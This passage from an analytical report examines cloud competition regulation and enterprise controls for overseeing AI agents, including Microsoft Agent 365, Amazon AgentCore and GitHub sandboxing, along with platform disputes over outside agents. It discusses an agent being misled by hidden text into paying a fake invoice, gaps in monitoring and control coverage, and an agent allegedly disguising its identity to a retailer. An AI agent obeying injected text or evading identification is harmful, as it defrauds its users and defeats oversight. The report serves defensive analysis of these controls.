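Some of the changes are directly relevant to oversight. AWS now lets customers use its identities with outside services, which could make a system that mixes providers easier to control. Microsoft has extended its management console to cover more of what customers run on Google's cloud. This lets customers monitor both clouds in one place but makes them more dependent on Microsoft's console. The CMA said that it was not yet clear how the changes would affect customers' choices and that managing programs across several clouds was still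 too hard.

Six months later, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies had cut switching fees but the CMA wanted further action. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) described remaining obstacles to switching providers and to using several clouds. In November the CMA turned to the controls themselves. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) reported that its latest questionnaire asked how developers use identity and access management, the systems that control who can do what.

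Separately, the CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences after its 2025 decision. Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA's October proposal on Microsoft's business software also cites barriers to switching. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of February 13, 2027, for the final ruling.

The European Commission has gone further on cloud services. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), it can designate a very large platform as a "gatekeeper" between businesses and their customers, which brings extra obligations. *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced inquiries into AWS and Azure even though neither met the law's numerical thresholds. By June 2026 the Commission had reached a preliminary view that both qualified. *Commission reaches preliminary position that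 Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cited lock-in and high switching costs, and said that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers choose a cloud.

The final designations followed on December 8, according to Euronews' *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules* (2026). The rules make it easier to transfer data, change providers and use several at once, Kitson (2026) wrote in *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*. Foo noted in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* that they also limit how far a gatekeeper may favour its own products. That limit could matter to an independent security company whose product competes with the provider's.

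The Commission wrote these obligations with services such as search engines and app stores in mind, and they may fit cloud computing badly. A third investigation, which is examining whether they work for cloud services, was still open when the Commission announced the designations, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

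### Does easier exit improve security?

The regulators base their case on price, choice, innovation and resilience. Neither the CMA's summary of its decision nor the Commission's announcements measure whether customers suffer fewer break-ins when they can leave a provider more easily. The closest evidence is on how quickly software companies fix known flaws, and it is mixed.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora et al., 2010) found that vendors repaired a flaw faster when more of their rivals shared it, probably because a rival's quick repair makes a slow vendor look bad. But *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) found that web browser makers responded faster to flaws in a more concentrated market, although the effect weakened when one maker became too dominant. This resembles the earlier invented example, in which medium lock-in gave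 the best result. However, browsers are free and easy to replace, so neither study shows what a right to leave would do for a cloud customer.

The same invented example shows how an exit right could fall short. At high lock-in, neglecting a control that costs 30 to maintain cost the vendor only 12, because customers noticed 30 percent of failures and left after only 5 percent of those. Suppose new rules double the chance of leaving to 10 percent, and stronger competition cuts the vendor's yearly margin from 80 to 60. Neglect then costs 0.3 × 0.10 × 600, or 18, which is still less than the cost of maintenance. At a 20 percent chance of leaving, neglect costs 36, so maintaining the control is cheaper. But if customers notice only one failure in ten, the cost of neglect drops back to 12. As in Burnat and Davidson's model, the right to leave does more for security when customers can also see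 what went wrong.

Using two clouds at once, instead of switching between them, can protect against outages, and the CMA counts this as a benefit of its work. The gain depends on how the customer divides the work. If each cloud fails 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the other, and Calder can run its payments on either, both will be down at once only 0.0001 percent of the time. If the payments need both clouds, they will be down about 0.2 percent of the time, twice as long as with one cloud. Calder must also keep two sets of permissions correct. And if it runs the same CrowdStrike software on both clouds, one bad file can still stop its systems on both.

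A fast, free way to export data also helps a thief who has an administrator's password. The criminals who stole data from Snowflake's customers logged in and copied it with ordinary commands, without needing to break the product. The easier it becomes for Calder to move its records, the more it needs a second login step and an alert on large exports.

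## What do AI agent platforms sell as oversight, and how much of it controls agents?

Microsoft Agent 365, which went on general sale on May 1, 2026, is a good test of these arguments because its buyers already depend on other Microsoft software. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it by mid-November. Registration only puts an agent on a list. Whether anything restrains the agent depends on the platform it runs on, the customer's licences and the rules the customer's administrators have set.

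Miller (2025) describes Agent 365 as a set of features drawn from other Microsoft products rather than a separate service. The most relevant of these products are Entra, which manages identities and sign-ins; Purview, which protects data; and Defender, which detects attacks.

### How an agent gets onto the list

If Calder builds its purchasing agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Microsoft automatically adds the agent to Agent 365. Microsoft does the same for agents built in its Foundry and Agent Builder tools, so some of the 50 million registrations probably required no decision by the customer.

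The agent receives its own identity in Entra and an entry in the registry. The entry can include the agent's owner, its permissions, the data and tools it can reach, and how much people use it (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026, *What's New in Agent 365*). An administrator can review these details before staff get the agent, then publish or reject it. The entry for an agent from another platform may contain only some of these details.

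Entra, the identity system, shows only agents that have an Entra identity, while the registry also includes agents without one, according to Microsoft's documentation. If Calder's registry lists ten agents, an administrator may have fewer than ten identities to cancel in an emergency.

Each agent identity also has a sponsor, an employee who is responsible for its access, which helps when the clerk who built an agent leaves the company. Microsoft launched a rule that automatically assigns a new owner to ownerless agents. At first, the rule covered only agents from Agent Builder, so Calder would have had to reassign its Copilot Studio agent by hand.

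### Which rules would stop the fake invoice?

Microsoft launched Agent 365 with several ways to block an agent or one of its actions. Some were still in preview, so customers could try them but Microsoft might change them. The table shows how the functions that Pozin and Baroudi describe would apply to Calder's $48,000 invoice.

| Function | What it can block | State in May 2026 | Effect on the fake invoice |
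|---|---|---|---|
| Registry block | The whole agent | Available | Stops it only if someone is already suspicious |
| Tool controls | A tool, for the whole company | Available | Stops it only by blocking the payment tool |
| Conditional Access | Sign-ins that break an access rule | Available for agents using an employee's access, preview for those using their own | Probably none, since the agent has permission to sign in |
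| Data loss prevention | The use or sending of protected files | Available | None, though it could stop a leak of salary data |
| Network filter | Malicious prompts and risky websites | Available for Copilot Studio agents and some devices | Might catch the hidden text |
| Defender blocking | Suspicious use of a tool | Preview | Might stop the payment if it looks unusual |

None of these functions compares the account number on an invoice with the supplier's record. Calder's best protection is still a payment system that accepts only accounts already on file, which doesn't require Agent 365. The console does more against other harms. For example, a rule that stops agents from emailing confidential files to outsiders would protect the employees whose salaries are in those files.

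Most of these barriers are outside the agent, in the sign-in system, the network or the software that handles the tool, so they are the kind of built-in rule that IMDA prefers.

At launch, Microsoft provided the least coverage for agents like the purchasing agent, which work in the background with their own credentials. Conditional Access and the related checks for stolen identities were still in preview for these agents, but were finished for agents that borrow an employee's access, such as one that sorts the employee's inbox.

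Agent 365 also collects evidence. Administrators can see an agent's sessions, users and errors, and export the activity data. Legal staff can preserve conversations with an agent and the documents it opened. Security staff can search the logs for risky settings, such as a tool that runs with the permissions of whoever built the agent. If a finance manager built Calder's agent that way, a junior clerk using it might be able to make payments that only the manager should make.

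The records are incomplete. A table in Microsoft's Foundry documentation for the preview programme showed that workflow agents appeared in the registry but sent no activity data. Sanfilippo's *Agent 365* (2026) found in July that the product still could not control or monitor some agent activity.

### A rule that missed two folders

A customer can pay for a control, set it up correctly and still not get the protection. In early 2026, a fault let Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, summarise emails marked confidential, even where customers had set a data loss prevention policy to keep Copilot away from them. The fault affected emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft attributed it to a coding error, released a fix, and said nobody had gained access to information they were not already allowed to see.

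The harm was limited because Copilot was summarising emails for people who could have opened them anyway. But customers had bought the policy to keep the text out of the AI system, and it failed to do that for those two folders.

If 30 percent of Calder's confidential emails were in the two folders, the policy's coverage would have dropped to 70 percent, but an administrator who checked the settings would probably still have found the policy switched on. Calder could not have repaired the fault, because Microsoft ran both the assistant and the policy.

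The policy apparently still worked in other folders, so it was a working control with a gap rather than a checkbox feature. The case also shows that a list of functions, including the table above, isn't enough to show how much protection a customer gets.

### Agents on other companies' platforms

Many companies build agents on more than one platform. Microsoft at first mainly helped customers discover agents outside its own tools, and it has since been adding ways to control them.

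In May 2026, administrators could use registry sync, a preview feature, to connect Agent 365 to Amazon's and Google's platforms and copy the agents there into its registry. From the registry, they could only delete those agents, and only where the other platform allowed it. Microsoft had promised a way to start and stop them "soon". Until then, a company that suspected an Amazon agent of paying a false invoice could use Microsoft's console to delete it, but had to use Amazon's own controls to pause it.

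By June, Microsoft also listed Salesforce and Databricks as supported platforms. In November it announced another preview, in which agents from 11 outside platforms, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and SAP, would receive their own Entra identities. It expected to finish the rollout in December. Once an agent has an identity, a customer can apply access rules to it, assess its risk and revoke its access. But Microsoft warned that capabilities would vary by platform, and the console shows agents' activity on only some of them.

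Suppose Calder has four agents in Copilot Studio, three on Amazon's platform and three on Salesforce's. After a sync, the registry lists all ten. If the Salesforce agents send no activity data, Calder can monitor only seven. If the access rules work only for the Copilot Studio agents, Calder can restrain only four. Judging coverage by the registry would therefore overstate how many agents Calder can monitor or restrain.

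Even an Entra identity lets Calder control an agent only in systems that check that identity. If one of the Amazon agents logs in to Calder's bank with a separate password, that password still works after Calder cancels the agent's Entra identity. Calder can fix this by routing the bank connection through Entra, but then it has one more connection to rebuild if it leaves Microsoft.

The makers of some outside agents have already integrated them with Agent 365. Even for these, Microsoft's list of partner products shows separately whether the console can register an agent and whether it can observe it. Sanfilippo found that connecting agents a company has built itself with other tools often takes work by developers and IT staff.

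### Agents that nobody registered

The agents that most need oversight may be the ones administrators don't know about. At launch, Microsoft offered an early version of a page that showed which Windows computers in a company were running OpenClaw, a popular agent that people install themselves. Administrators could use Intune, Microsoft's device management product, to block what Microsoft called "common ways that OpenClaw runs", so the block may not cover every way of running it. Microsoft planned to add other agents, such as Claude Code.

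Discovery of local agents was generally available by November, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026). It required the higher of Defender's two device protection plans.

These tools work on computers that the company manages, so Intune cannot control an agent that a Calder clerk runs on a home computer. Registry sync has a similar limit, because an administrator must first connect the outside platform. It can reveal a forgotten agent in Calder's own Amazon account, but not one in an account the clerk opened with a personal credit card. Calder would have to rely on its bank and email systems to block the agent's login.

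### What the price includes

Microsoft gives every customer with a cloud subscription the basic functions at no additional cost, including agent identities, the registry, simple usage figures and the ability to block or delete an agent by hand. Most of the automatic rules require a paid licence, including Conditional Access, data loss prevention, tool controls and threat blocking. Registry sync also requires one. Microsoft's licensing answers list audit logs as both free and paid, so it is hard to tell what a customer gains by paying for them.

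With Agent 365, Microsoft gives customers a basic view for free and charges more for enforcement. When it sold email logs, customers paid extra for the evidence itself. A small company with three agents and an attentive administrator may manage with the free functions, but a company with thousands of agents can't watch them all by hand. At that scale, a list with a manual off switch is closer to a checkbox feature.

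"No additional cost" also depends on what the customer already has. Microsoft lists blocking unsanctioned local agents among the free features, but elsewhere in the same answers it says Intune cannot block OpenClaw unless the customer has E5 or equivalent security products.

The list price of Agent 365 stayed at $15 per user per month between May and August, but Microsoft changed the conditions for buying it. Topedia's *New licensing prerequisites for Agent 365* (2026) reported in June that an enterprise user now needs E5, or a cheaper licence together with both the Defender and Purview suites. Microsoft gives the example of a company with 5,000 employees on E3 with Copilot, its AI assistant, and 1,000 on E5. The company can buy Agent 365 only for the 1,000. Contracts signed before the change stay valid until renewal.

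The cost to Calder depends on whether its agents use employees' access or have their own. Microsoft requires a licence for anyone who lets an agent use their access, and for the owner, sponsor or manager of an agent that has its own (*Agent 365 FAQs 13 August 2026*, 2026). One licensed person can oversee any number of agents. If a single manager fills all three roles for the purchasing agent, Calder might need only one licence, at $180 a year. If 60 employees also let agents use their mailboxes, it would need about 60 licences, at $10,800 a year.

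Upgrading an employee from E3 to E5 costs more than Agent 365 itself. At the 2024 price of E5, and with the same assumed 60 percent premium as before, the upgrade adds about $21 a month. Covering an E3 user therefore costs about $36 a month instead of $15, or about $26,000 a year for 60 users.

Charging per user rather than per agent helps oversight because Calder pays nothing extra to register another agent under a licensed sponsor, whereas a fee per agent would give it a reason to leave some unregistered. But if an agent belongs to an unlicensed employee, the customer is not entitled to the paid protections for that agent's activity and may be in breach of its contract. Microsoft recommends licensing everyone who interacts with agents, but concedes that customers may find this difficult because they have limited ability to see who those people are. For Calder, following that advice could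 mean paying for all its office staff, as the earlier examples assumed.

Microsoft charges separately for Windows 365 for Agents, which gives an agent its own cloud computer. This is one of the stronger controls on offer because it limits what a misled agent can reach. It costs $0.40 an hour, or about $3,500 a year for an agent that runs day and night, which is almost 20 times the price of its sponsor's licence.

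### What customers already had

Several of these functions are older than Agent 365. *Agent 365 Not Necessarily Required for Agent Governance* (Sanfilippo, July 2026) reported that Microsoft's earlier tools for governing agents were still available without it. These tools are spread over several products and administration pages, with gaps and overlaps, and some need their own licences, but they may be enough for a company with few agents. Sanfilippo added that knowing which functions don't require Agent 365 could help customers negotiate with Microsoft.

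This matters for lock-in because it separates two things a buyer might pay for, a new control and a single place to manage existing controls. The second can also be valuable. If Calder's administrator must change a rule on four pages, they will sometimes forget one. A console that makes all four changes at once could reduce mistakes, even if it adds no new way to block an agent.

The boundary between the two has moved since Sanfilippo wrote. Early in August, Microsoft changed its instructions for access policies on autonomous agents, according to Entra Diff's *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft had listed a standard Entra licence as the requirement and warned that an Agent 365 licence would soon be necessary. It now lists the Agent 365 licence as the requirement.

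In a related change, Microsoft removed a cheaper way to get several controls. Customers without the larger E5 or E7 packages could previously combine an Agent 365 licence with only the individual Entra licences they needed. Entra Diff's *Licensing Agent Id* (2026) compares the old and new text and shows that Microsoft deleted this option, so customers must now have one of those packages first.

Microsoft says Agent 365 relies on functions in the other products. That is plausible for finding agents on laptops, which Defender does. It is less convincing for the access policies, which customers could previously set with an Entra licence. But software companies often let customers try a preview on their existing licences and then charge for the finished function, and Microsoft had given notice. Either way, customers pay more for policies that may not block anything new.

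In November, however, Microsoft gave customers without Agent 365 access to some figures on agents' use, errors and running time, Digital Matters reported. In August, Sanfilippo still argued in *Should Your Organization Buy Agent 365?* (2026) that organisations without the product had other options and that some could avoid substantial costs.

### Other places to put the barrier

Amazon's AgentCore platform enforces rules when an agent tries to use a tool. Requests to systems such as a payment service go through a gateway, which checks each one against the customer's policy and refuses it unless a rule allows it. Calder could write a rule that lets the purchasing agent pay up to $5,000 at a time. That would block the $48,000 invoice but not ten invoices of $4,800, so Calder would still need a control on the account.

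The gateway can serve agents that use other companies' models and development tools, as long as their requests go through it. An agent that also has the bank's password can bypass the gateway. Customers can also run the policy in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. This helps them find bad rules before those rules stop real work, but a company that never leaves that mode gets only monitoring from the policy.

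Customers write AgentCore policies in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed. Calder could therefore move its rules to another system that supports Cedar, but it would have to reconnect the tools and match the names of its agents and users. Of the leaving costs listed earlier, this would mainly reduce the $25,000 for rewriting policies.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has a coding assistant, also called Copilot, that runs commands on developers' computers. A bad command could delete files or send passwords to a stranger. In October 2026, GitHub introduced local sandboxing, which confines those commands to the parts of the computer that the rules allow. A company can set restrictions that its developers cannot weaken. GitHub does not charge extra for this.

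GitHub probably gives away this strong control, while its parent company charges for others, partly because the sandbox makes the agent more valuable. A developer who must approve every command will give Copilot less work than one who knows it is confined to a single folder. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that customers delegate more when they can check or limit the result cheaply. The sandbox also runs on the customer's computer, so it costs GitHub little to operate.

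HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, relies more on human approval. The Breeze agents that Staufer and colleagues examined need approval for their actions by default, but agents triggered by an event can run in the background without it. Calder might keep the default for an agent that drafts a reply to a customer and drop it for one that updates 3,000 records overnight, even though the second agent could do more damage before anybody noticed.

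| Product | Where the barrier sits | Does it control rivals' agents? | What the customer can take elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | In the sign-in, network and data systems around the agent | Partly, depending on the platform | Activity data, while the rules stay in Microsoft's products |
| Amazon AgentCore policies | At a gateway between the agent and its tools | Yes, if their requests use the gateway | Rules in an open language, but not the connections |
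| GitHub Copilot sandbox | On the developer's computer, around the agent's commands | No, it restrains Copilot | A list of restrictions to set up again |
| HubSpot Breeze approvals | In the platform that runs the agent | No, they apply to Breeze agents | Little, since the settings belong to Breeze |

The products differ in what they protect, so the table does not rank them. It does suggest that strong enforcement doesn't require tight vendor lock-in. Amazon's gateway blocks individual actions and uses portable rules, while HubSpot's approvals are easier to bypass and harder to move to another vendor. Agent 365 covers more kinds of agents than the others, but it can monitor many of them more fully than it can control them.

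### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

Buyers could judge these products more easily if vendors published test results. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues looked for such results, among much other information. They started with 95 candidates, found mainly through searches by AI models, and kept 30. Each agent had to act with limited human involvement, pursue complex goals, change things in other systems and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill and suitable for general work, and it needed some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

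Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. Each person handled particular questions for every agent, which helped keep the answers consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They disagreed on 37 entries, less than 3 percent, and settled those by discussion. They also gave companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23 percent of the companies had replied at all by publication, and the researchers received substantive comments on four agents.

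Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

Thirteen of the 30 products were enterprise platforms, including Copilot Studio, and these had the largest gaps in safety information. The researchers checked eight safety topics for each product, such as guardrails, risk evaluation and known incidents, and found no information for 66 percent of the entries on enterprise platforms, compared with 44 percent for chat products. Seven of the 13 platforms described ways for customers to set up guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment.

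Vendors of enterprise platforms tended to define safety as compliance and data security, which may be why certificates were easier to find than test results. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results. A data security certificate can be accurate and useful, but Calder can't use it to estimate how often an agent would obey a false invoice.

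A vendor may have controls that it does not disclose publicly. It may test its agents thoroughly but show the results only to large customers under a confidentiality agreement, and it may have good reason to withhold details that would help attackers. The index therefore uses "none found" where its researchers found no public information, and "none" only where they confirmed that something did not exist. The index describes the end of 2025, so it does not show whether Agent 365 works.

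More disclosure doesn't guarantee a safer product. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight topics, but one of those topics was known security incidents, and Claude Code had some. Researchers also probe well-known products more often, so a vendor may have no reported incidents only because its product has received less attention.

For a buyer, though, a vendor that keeps its results private is similar to one that has none. A bank may be able to demand a private briefing before it signs, but Calder has to choose based on feature lists, certificates and prices.

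Most of the agents also combine a model from one company with software from another, and AI Agent Index's *Further Details* notes that no single party is clearly responsible for the whole. If Calder's agent used OpenAI's model, HubSpot's platform and Microsoft's console, each company could publish accurate results for its own part even if no one had tested the three together.

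## When does a platform's rule against outside agents protect customers, and when does it protect revenue?

Suppose Calder buys packaging on a large online marketplace, and a clerk asks another company's agent to compare prices and place the orders. The agent works inside the clerk's account, so it may look to the marketplace much like a thief with a stolen password, and the marketplace blocks it. The block may well prevent some fraud, but it also leaves Calder with only the marketplace's own agent.

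Agent 365 lets the customer decide which unregistered agents to block, whereas in the disputes over Amazon, Slack and SAP, the platform made that decision, sometimes against its customers' wishes.

### Who may let software use an account?

Zhang and Xu (2026) model this choice in *Delegation Rights*. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to let software do what the holder may already do by hand. The holder can withdraw permission at any time, the account stays in the holder's name, and the software gains no powers the holder lacks. The right does not cover copying a platform's data in bulk or bypassing its security.

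In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before bargaining over the gains. Calder, as the user, would write purchasing rules and check the first orders. The agent provider would adapt its software to the marketplace's pages and add logging, and the marketplace would pay for fraud detection and reliable servers. None of them can recover these investments if the bargaining fails.

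The three then divide the gains by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which they could join. Their shares are:

- user: (2*G* + *D* + *M* − 2*I*)/6
- agent provider: (2*G* + *D* + *I* − 2*M*)/6
- platform: (2*G* + *M* + *I* − 2*D*)/6

*G* is the value, after subtracting harm, when Calder, the provider and the platform all cooperate. *M* is the value of ordering by hand. *I* is what the provider and the platform could earn from a joint product without Calder's preparation. *D* is what Calder and the provider could achieve if the platform refused to cooperate.

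Only *D* depends on who controls access. Under platform control it is zero, because the platform can shut the agent out. Under user control it is positive, because Calder may keep using the agent whatever the platform thinks. With invented values of $60,000 for *G*, $24,000 for *M* and $12,000 for *I*, the yearly shares are:

| Rule | User | Agent provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control (*D* = 0) | $20,000 | $14,000 | $26,000 |
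| User control (*D* = $12,000) | $22,000 | $16,000 | $22,000 |

The veto moves $4,000 to the platform. That transfer alone costs society nothing, but it changes what the provider is willing to build. Suppose an improvement costs the provider $3,300 and raises *G* by $9,000 and *D* by $3,000. Under platform control, the provider receives a third of the increase in *G*, or $3,000, and drops the project. Under user control, it also receives a sixth of the increase in *D*, for a total of $3,500, and goes ahead. Calder has the same reason to put less work into its purchasing rules under a veto. Zhang and Xu prove that a veto never raises either party's investment if the outcome is stable and no party's investment makes another's less worthwhile.

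User control leaves a different problem, which is that the provider may not pay for security that mainly protects others. Suppose a stronger login check would prevent $9,000 of fraud a year against the marketplace and its other customers. The provider again receives a third of the benefit, or $3,000, so it will not pay $4,000 for the check. Liability or a payment between the parties could make the check worthwhile for the provider, but a right to delegate doesn't do so by itself.

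### What certification changes

Under certified delegation, somebody publishes a limit on expected harm. A platform may shut out an agent that exceeds the limit, but may not refuse one that meets it merely for being software. The certificate therefore determines who controls access, as well as providing information about safety.

Access becomes a reward for investing in safety. In the model, expected harm is

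*ρ*₀/(1 + *ρ*₁*i*)

where *i* is the provider's investment, *ρ*₀ is the harm if it invests nothing, and *ρ*₁ is how well investment reduces harm. In the main simulation *ρ*₀ is 0.15, *ρ*₁ is 2 and the best limit is 0.0305, so the provider must invest (0.15/0.0305 − 1)/2, or 1.96, to qualify.

The provider will seek a certificate only if access is worth more to it than the cost of qualifying. With the figures above, protection adds $2,000 a year to the provider's share of Calder's business, so a provider whose agent already met the limit would pay up to that much for the certificate. A very strict limit therefore has the same result as platform control, because no provider applies, while a very loose one amounts to user control.

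| Simulated rule | Provider's investment | Social welfare | Loss compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 1.89 | 10.90 | None |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, not from market estimates. The reported results also don't quite match the paper's formulas, which give losses of about 21, 19 and 12 percent for the reported investments, but the ranking is the same. Certified delegation did best in 13 of 14 variations, though a note in the paper leaves it unclear whether the listed variations match the simulation code.

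The simulation is better evidence about investment than about safety because it uses a single number for the provider's work on both useful functions and safety. User control encourages investment, so in the simulation it even produces slightly less harm than platform control. In a separate exercise, Zhang and Xu assumed a higher starting risk and let only 15 percent of the provider's investment go to safety under user control. Platform control then did better at 3,166 of the points they compared, and user control did better at 3,737.

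In an illustration based on online shopping, which assumes a market worth $50 billion a year, $3.73 billion of the gain from certification comes from better agents and $0.05 billion from reduced harm. The best limit in the main simulation requires more investment than providers would make just to get access, so somebody would have to add a subsidy or another incentive.

The model does not determine who should certify. A platform knows its own systems best but may compete with the applicant, and a government may update its rules too slowly. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight when the platform is a competitor, although certificates also have weaknesses.

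### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. The agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to proceed. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store, according to a US appeals court opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026).

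The main dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is over the user-agent string, a short piece of text that browsers can send to websites. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when its agent was active. Amazon has a plausible security reason to want the agent identified, since a retailer that can recognise agents can check their orders for fraud. But identification would also have let Amazon block the agent, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to avoid it. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reported Amazon's accusation that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to Smith, the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first managed to block the agent.

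The screenshots also raise a privacy concern. The trial judge found strong evidence that private account information reached Perplexity's servers, with the user's permission but without Amazon's.

Amazon's commercial interest is just as clear, since it launched its own AI agents in 2025. Zhang and Xu point out that an outside agent may also weaken Amazon's advertising. If Calder's agent goes straight to the cheapest box, no clerk sees the sponsored listings above it. This gives Amazon a motive to restrict outside agents but does not prove that the motive was decisive.

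Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws. In March 2026 the trial judge called the decision close but barred Perplexity's Comet agent from customers' accounts. The appeals court soon suspended that order and cancelled it on August 4. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because the user's browser contacts Amazon and Perplexity's servers do not.

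Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the judges also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and thought little of its argument that the agent might not choose the best product or price. It is odd for a retailer to claim this as a harm to customers who had chosen the agent themselves.

This ruling counts only partly against Amazon's security case, because the court was deciding on a temporary order with an incomplete record and left open claims based on contracts. It also said the result might differ for a more independent agent, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set conditions for its store through its terms of service.

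On September 10 the appeals court left its ruling in place despite Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month Amazon blocked Meta's AI product Muse from its store and filed a new version of its complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The court's reasoning depended on how Comet communicates, so the outcome could change if the court misunderstood this.

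Under certified delegation, an agent that identified itself and met the published limit would keep its access, so its maker would have much less reason to hide its identity.

### Slack's limits on copying messages

In May 2025, Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed the terms for its APIs, the interfaces through which outside programs read and write data. The new terms applied immediately to new apps and from June 30 to existing ones (Slack, *API Terms of Service updates*, 2025). They allowed developers to distribute apps commercially only through Slack's own marketplace and set tighter limits on storing and sharing data.

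The most important limits are on copying data. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) lists bans on exporting messages in bulk, keeping long-term copies or indexes, and using the data in large language models. These bans affect companies such as Glean, which builds a search index from a customer's documents and messages so staff can search them all in one place.

Salesforce said it was protecting customer data, and extra copies do create risk. Suppose a Calder manager posts a bank password in Slack and deletes it ten minutes later. If a search company has already copied the message, the password may survive in its index. An employee who has lost access to a private channel may also still find its messages through the search company if the index has the old permissions.

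Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) reported that Glean told customers the change would hamper their ability to use their own data with their chosen AI platform. Salesforce sells AI agents too, so it stands to gain if a rival's search works less well. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company, judged that losing long-term indexing could seriously harm Glean's product.

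The security and commercial reasons are both credible here, but the ban goes further than security requires. Slack could have allowed an index on condition that its owner apply every deletion and permission change within, say, five minutes. Instead, it offers live searches through a Real-Time Search API, which it added to the same part of its terms in October 2025, along with wording on temporary caching (*Slack's API terms update*, 2025). It also clarified that this part applies to third parties, because customers could now use the Data Access API themselves. An outside search company can therefore still serve Slack users, but it must query Slack for each search, and a customer with its own programmers has more freedom than one that relies on a supplier.

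### SAP and the approved route

Many large companies use SAP's software to run their accounts, orders and stock. On April 27, 2026, SAP published a policy that bars outside AI agents from using its APIs except through designs SAP has endorsed. The restriction covers generative or partly autonomous AI that plans, selects or executes a series of API calls, according to the clause quoted in Waehner's *Data Ownership in the Age of Agentic AI*.

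In a presentation to customers, SAP (2026) gave two main reasons for its rule against outside agents: unsupervised "shadow agents" can get past security barriers, and automated traffic arrives in bursts that its systems were not built to absorb. Its charts show sharp peaks in requests from AI bots. These are SAP's own figures, but the problem is plausible because a badly designed agent can repeat a failed request thousands of times, far more than a person would.

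SAP also has a commercial interest in how outside agents connect. They can reach SAP data through a gateway in its Integration Suite, and SAP plans to add a way to charge for the tools that agents use there. In an article it sponsored on VentureBeat, SAP also said that agents could learn the structure of its software, which it developed over five decades, as well as the customer's own data. That may be a fair reason to protect SAP's intellectual property, but protecting it doesn't make Calder's invoices safer.

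SAP's statements differ on how freely outside agents can connect to its systems. In its presentation, SAP tells customers that they may use any outside AI platform that connects through an endorsed design and open protocols, including MCP, which links agents to data and tools, and A2A, which lets agents from different makers work together. But SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, said agents could connect only by A2A through Joule, SAP's own assistant, according to Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't*. The difference matters to rivals because MCP lets their agents use SAP's tools directly, whereas going through Joule means relying on a competitor's agent to do the work.

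If traffic is the danger, a rate limit should deal with most of it. If the system can safely handle 1,000 requests an hour from each customer, an outside agent that makes 200 is no threat, but a Joule agent that makes 2,000 is. SAP uses rate limits, and its chief executive, Christian Klein, defended slowing down mass requests in remarks quoted by ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. The ban on outside agents therefore needs another justification, such as what an agent might do with its permissions.

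Customers objected within two days of publication, when the German-speaking SAP users' group, DSAG, called for clarification in *New SAP API Policy* (2026). Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* cited a 2017 controversy over charges for indirect access to SAP systems and advised companies not to sign long contracts for outside AI that depends on SAP data.

SAP has kept the policy but promises to talk to customers before it restricts anyone and not to block anyone automatically. It is stricter about one interface, ODP-RFC, through which customers send large amounts of data to other companies' systems. SAP scheduled a patch against this use for June 9 and let affected customers postpone it until December 31, 2026.

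### Signs that a rule serves safety

Zhang and Xu recommend published standards, equal treatment, refusals based on evidence, and appeals. These suggest four signs an outsider can look for.

| Sign | Amazon | Slack | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own agents follow the same rule | No evidence of it | No, the data limits apply to third parties | Unclear |
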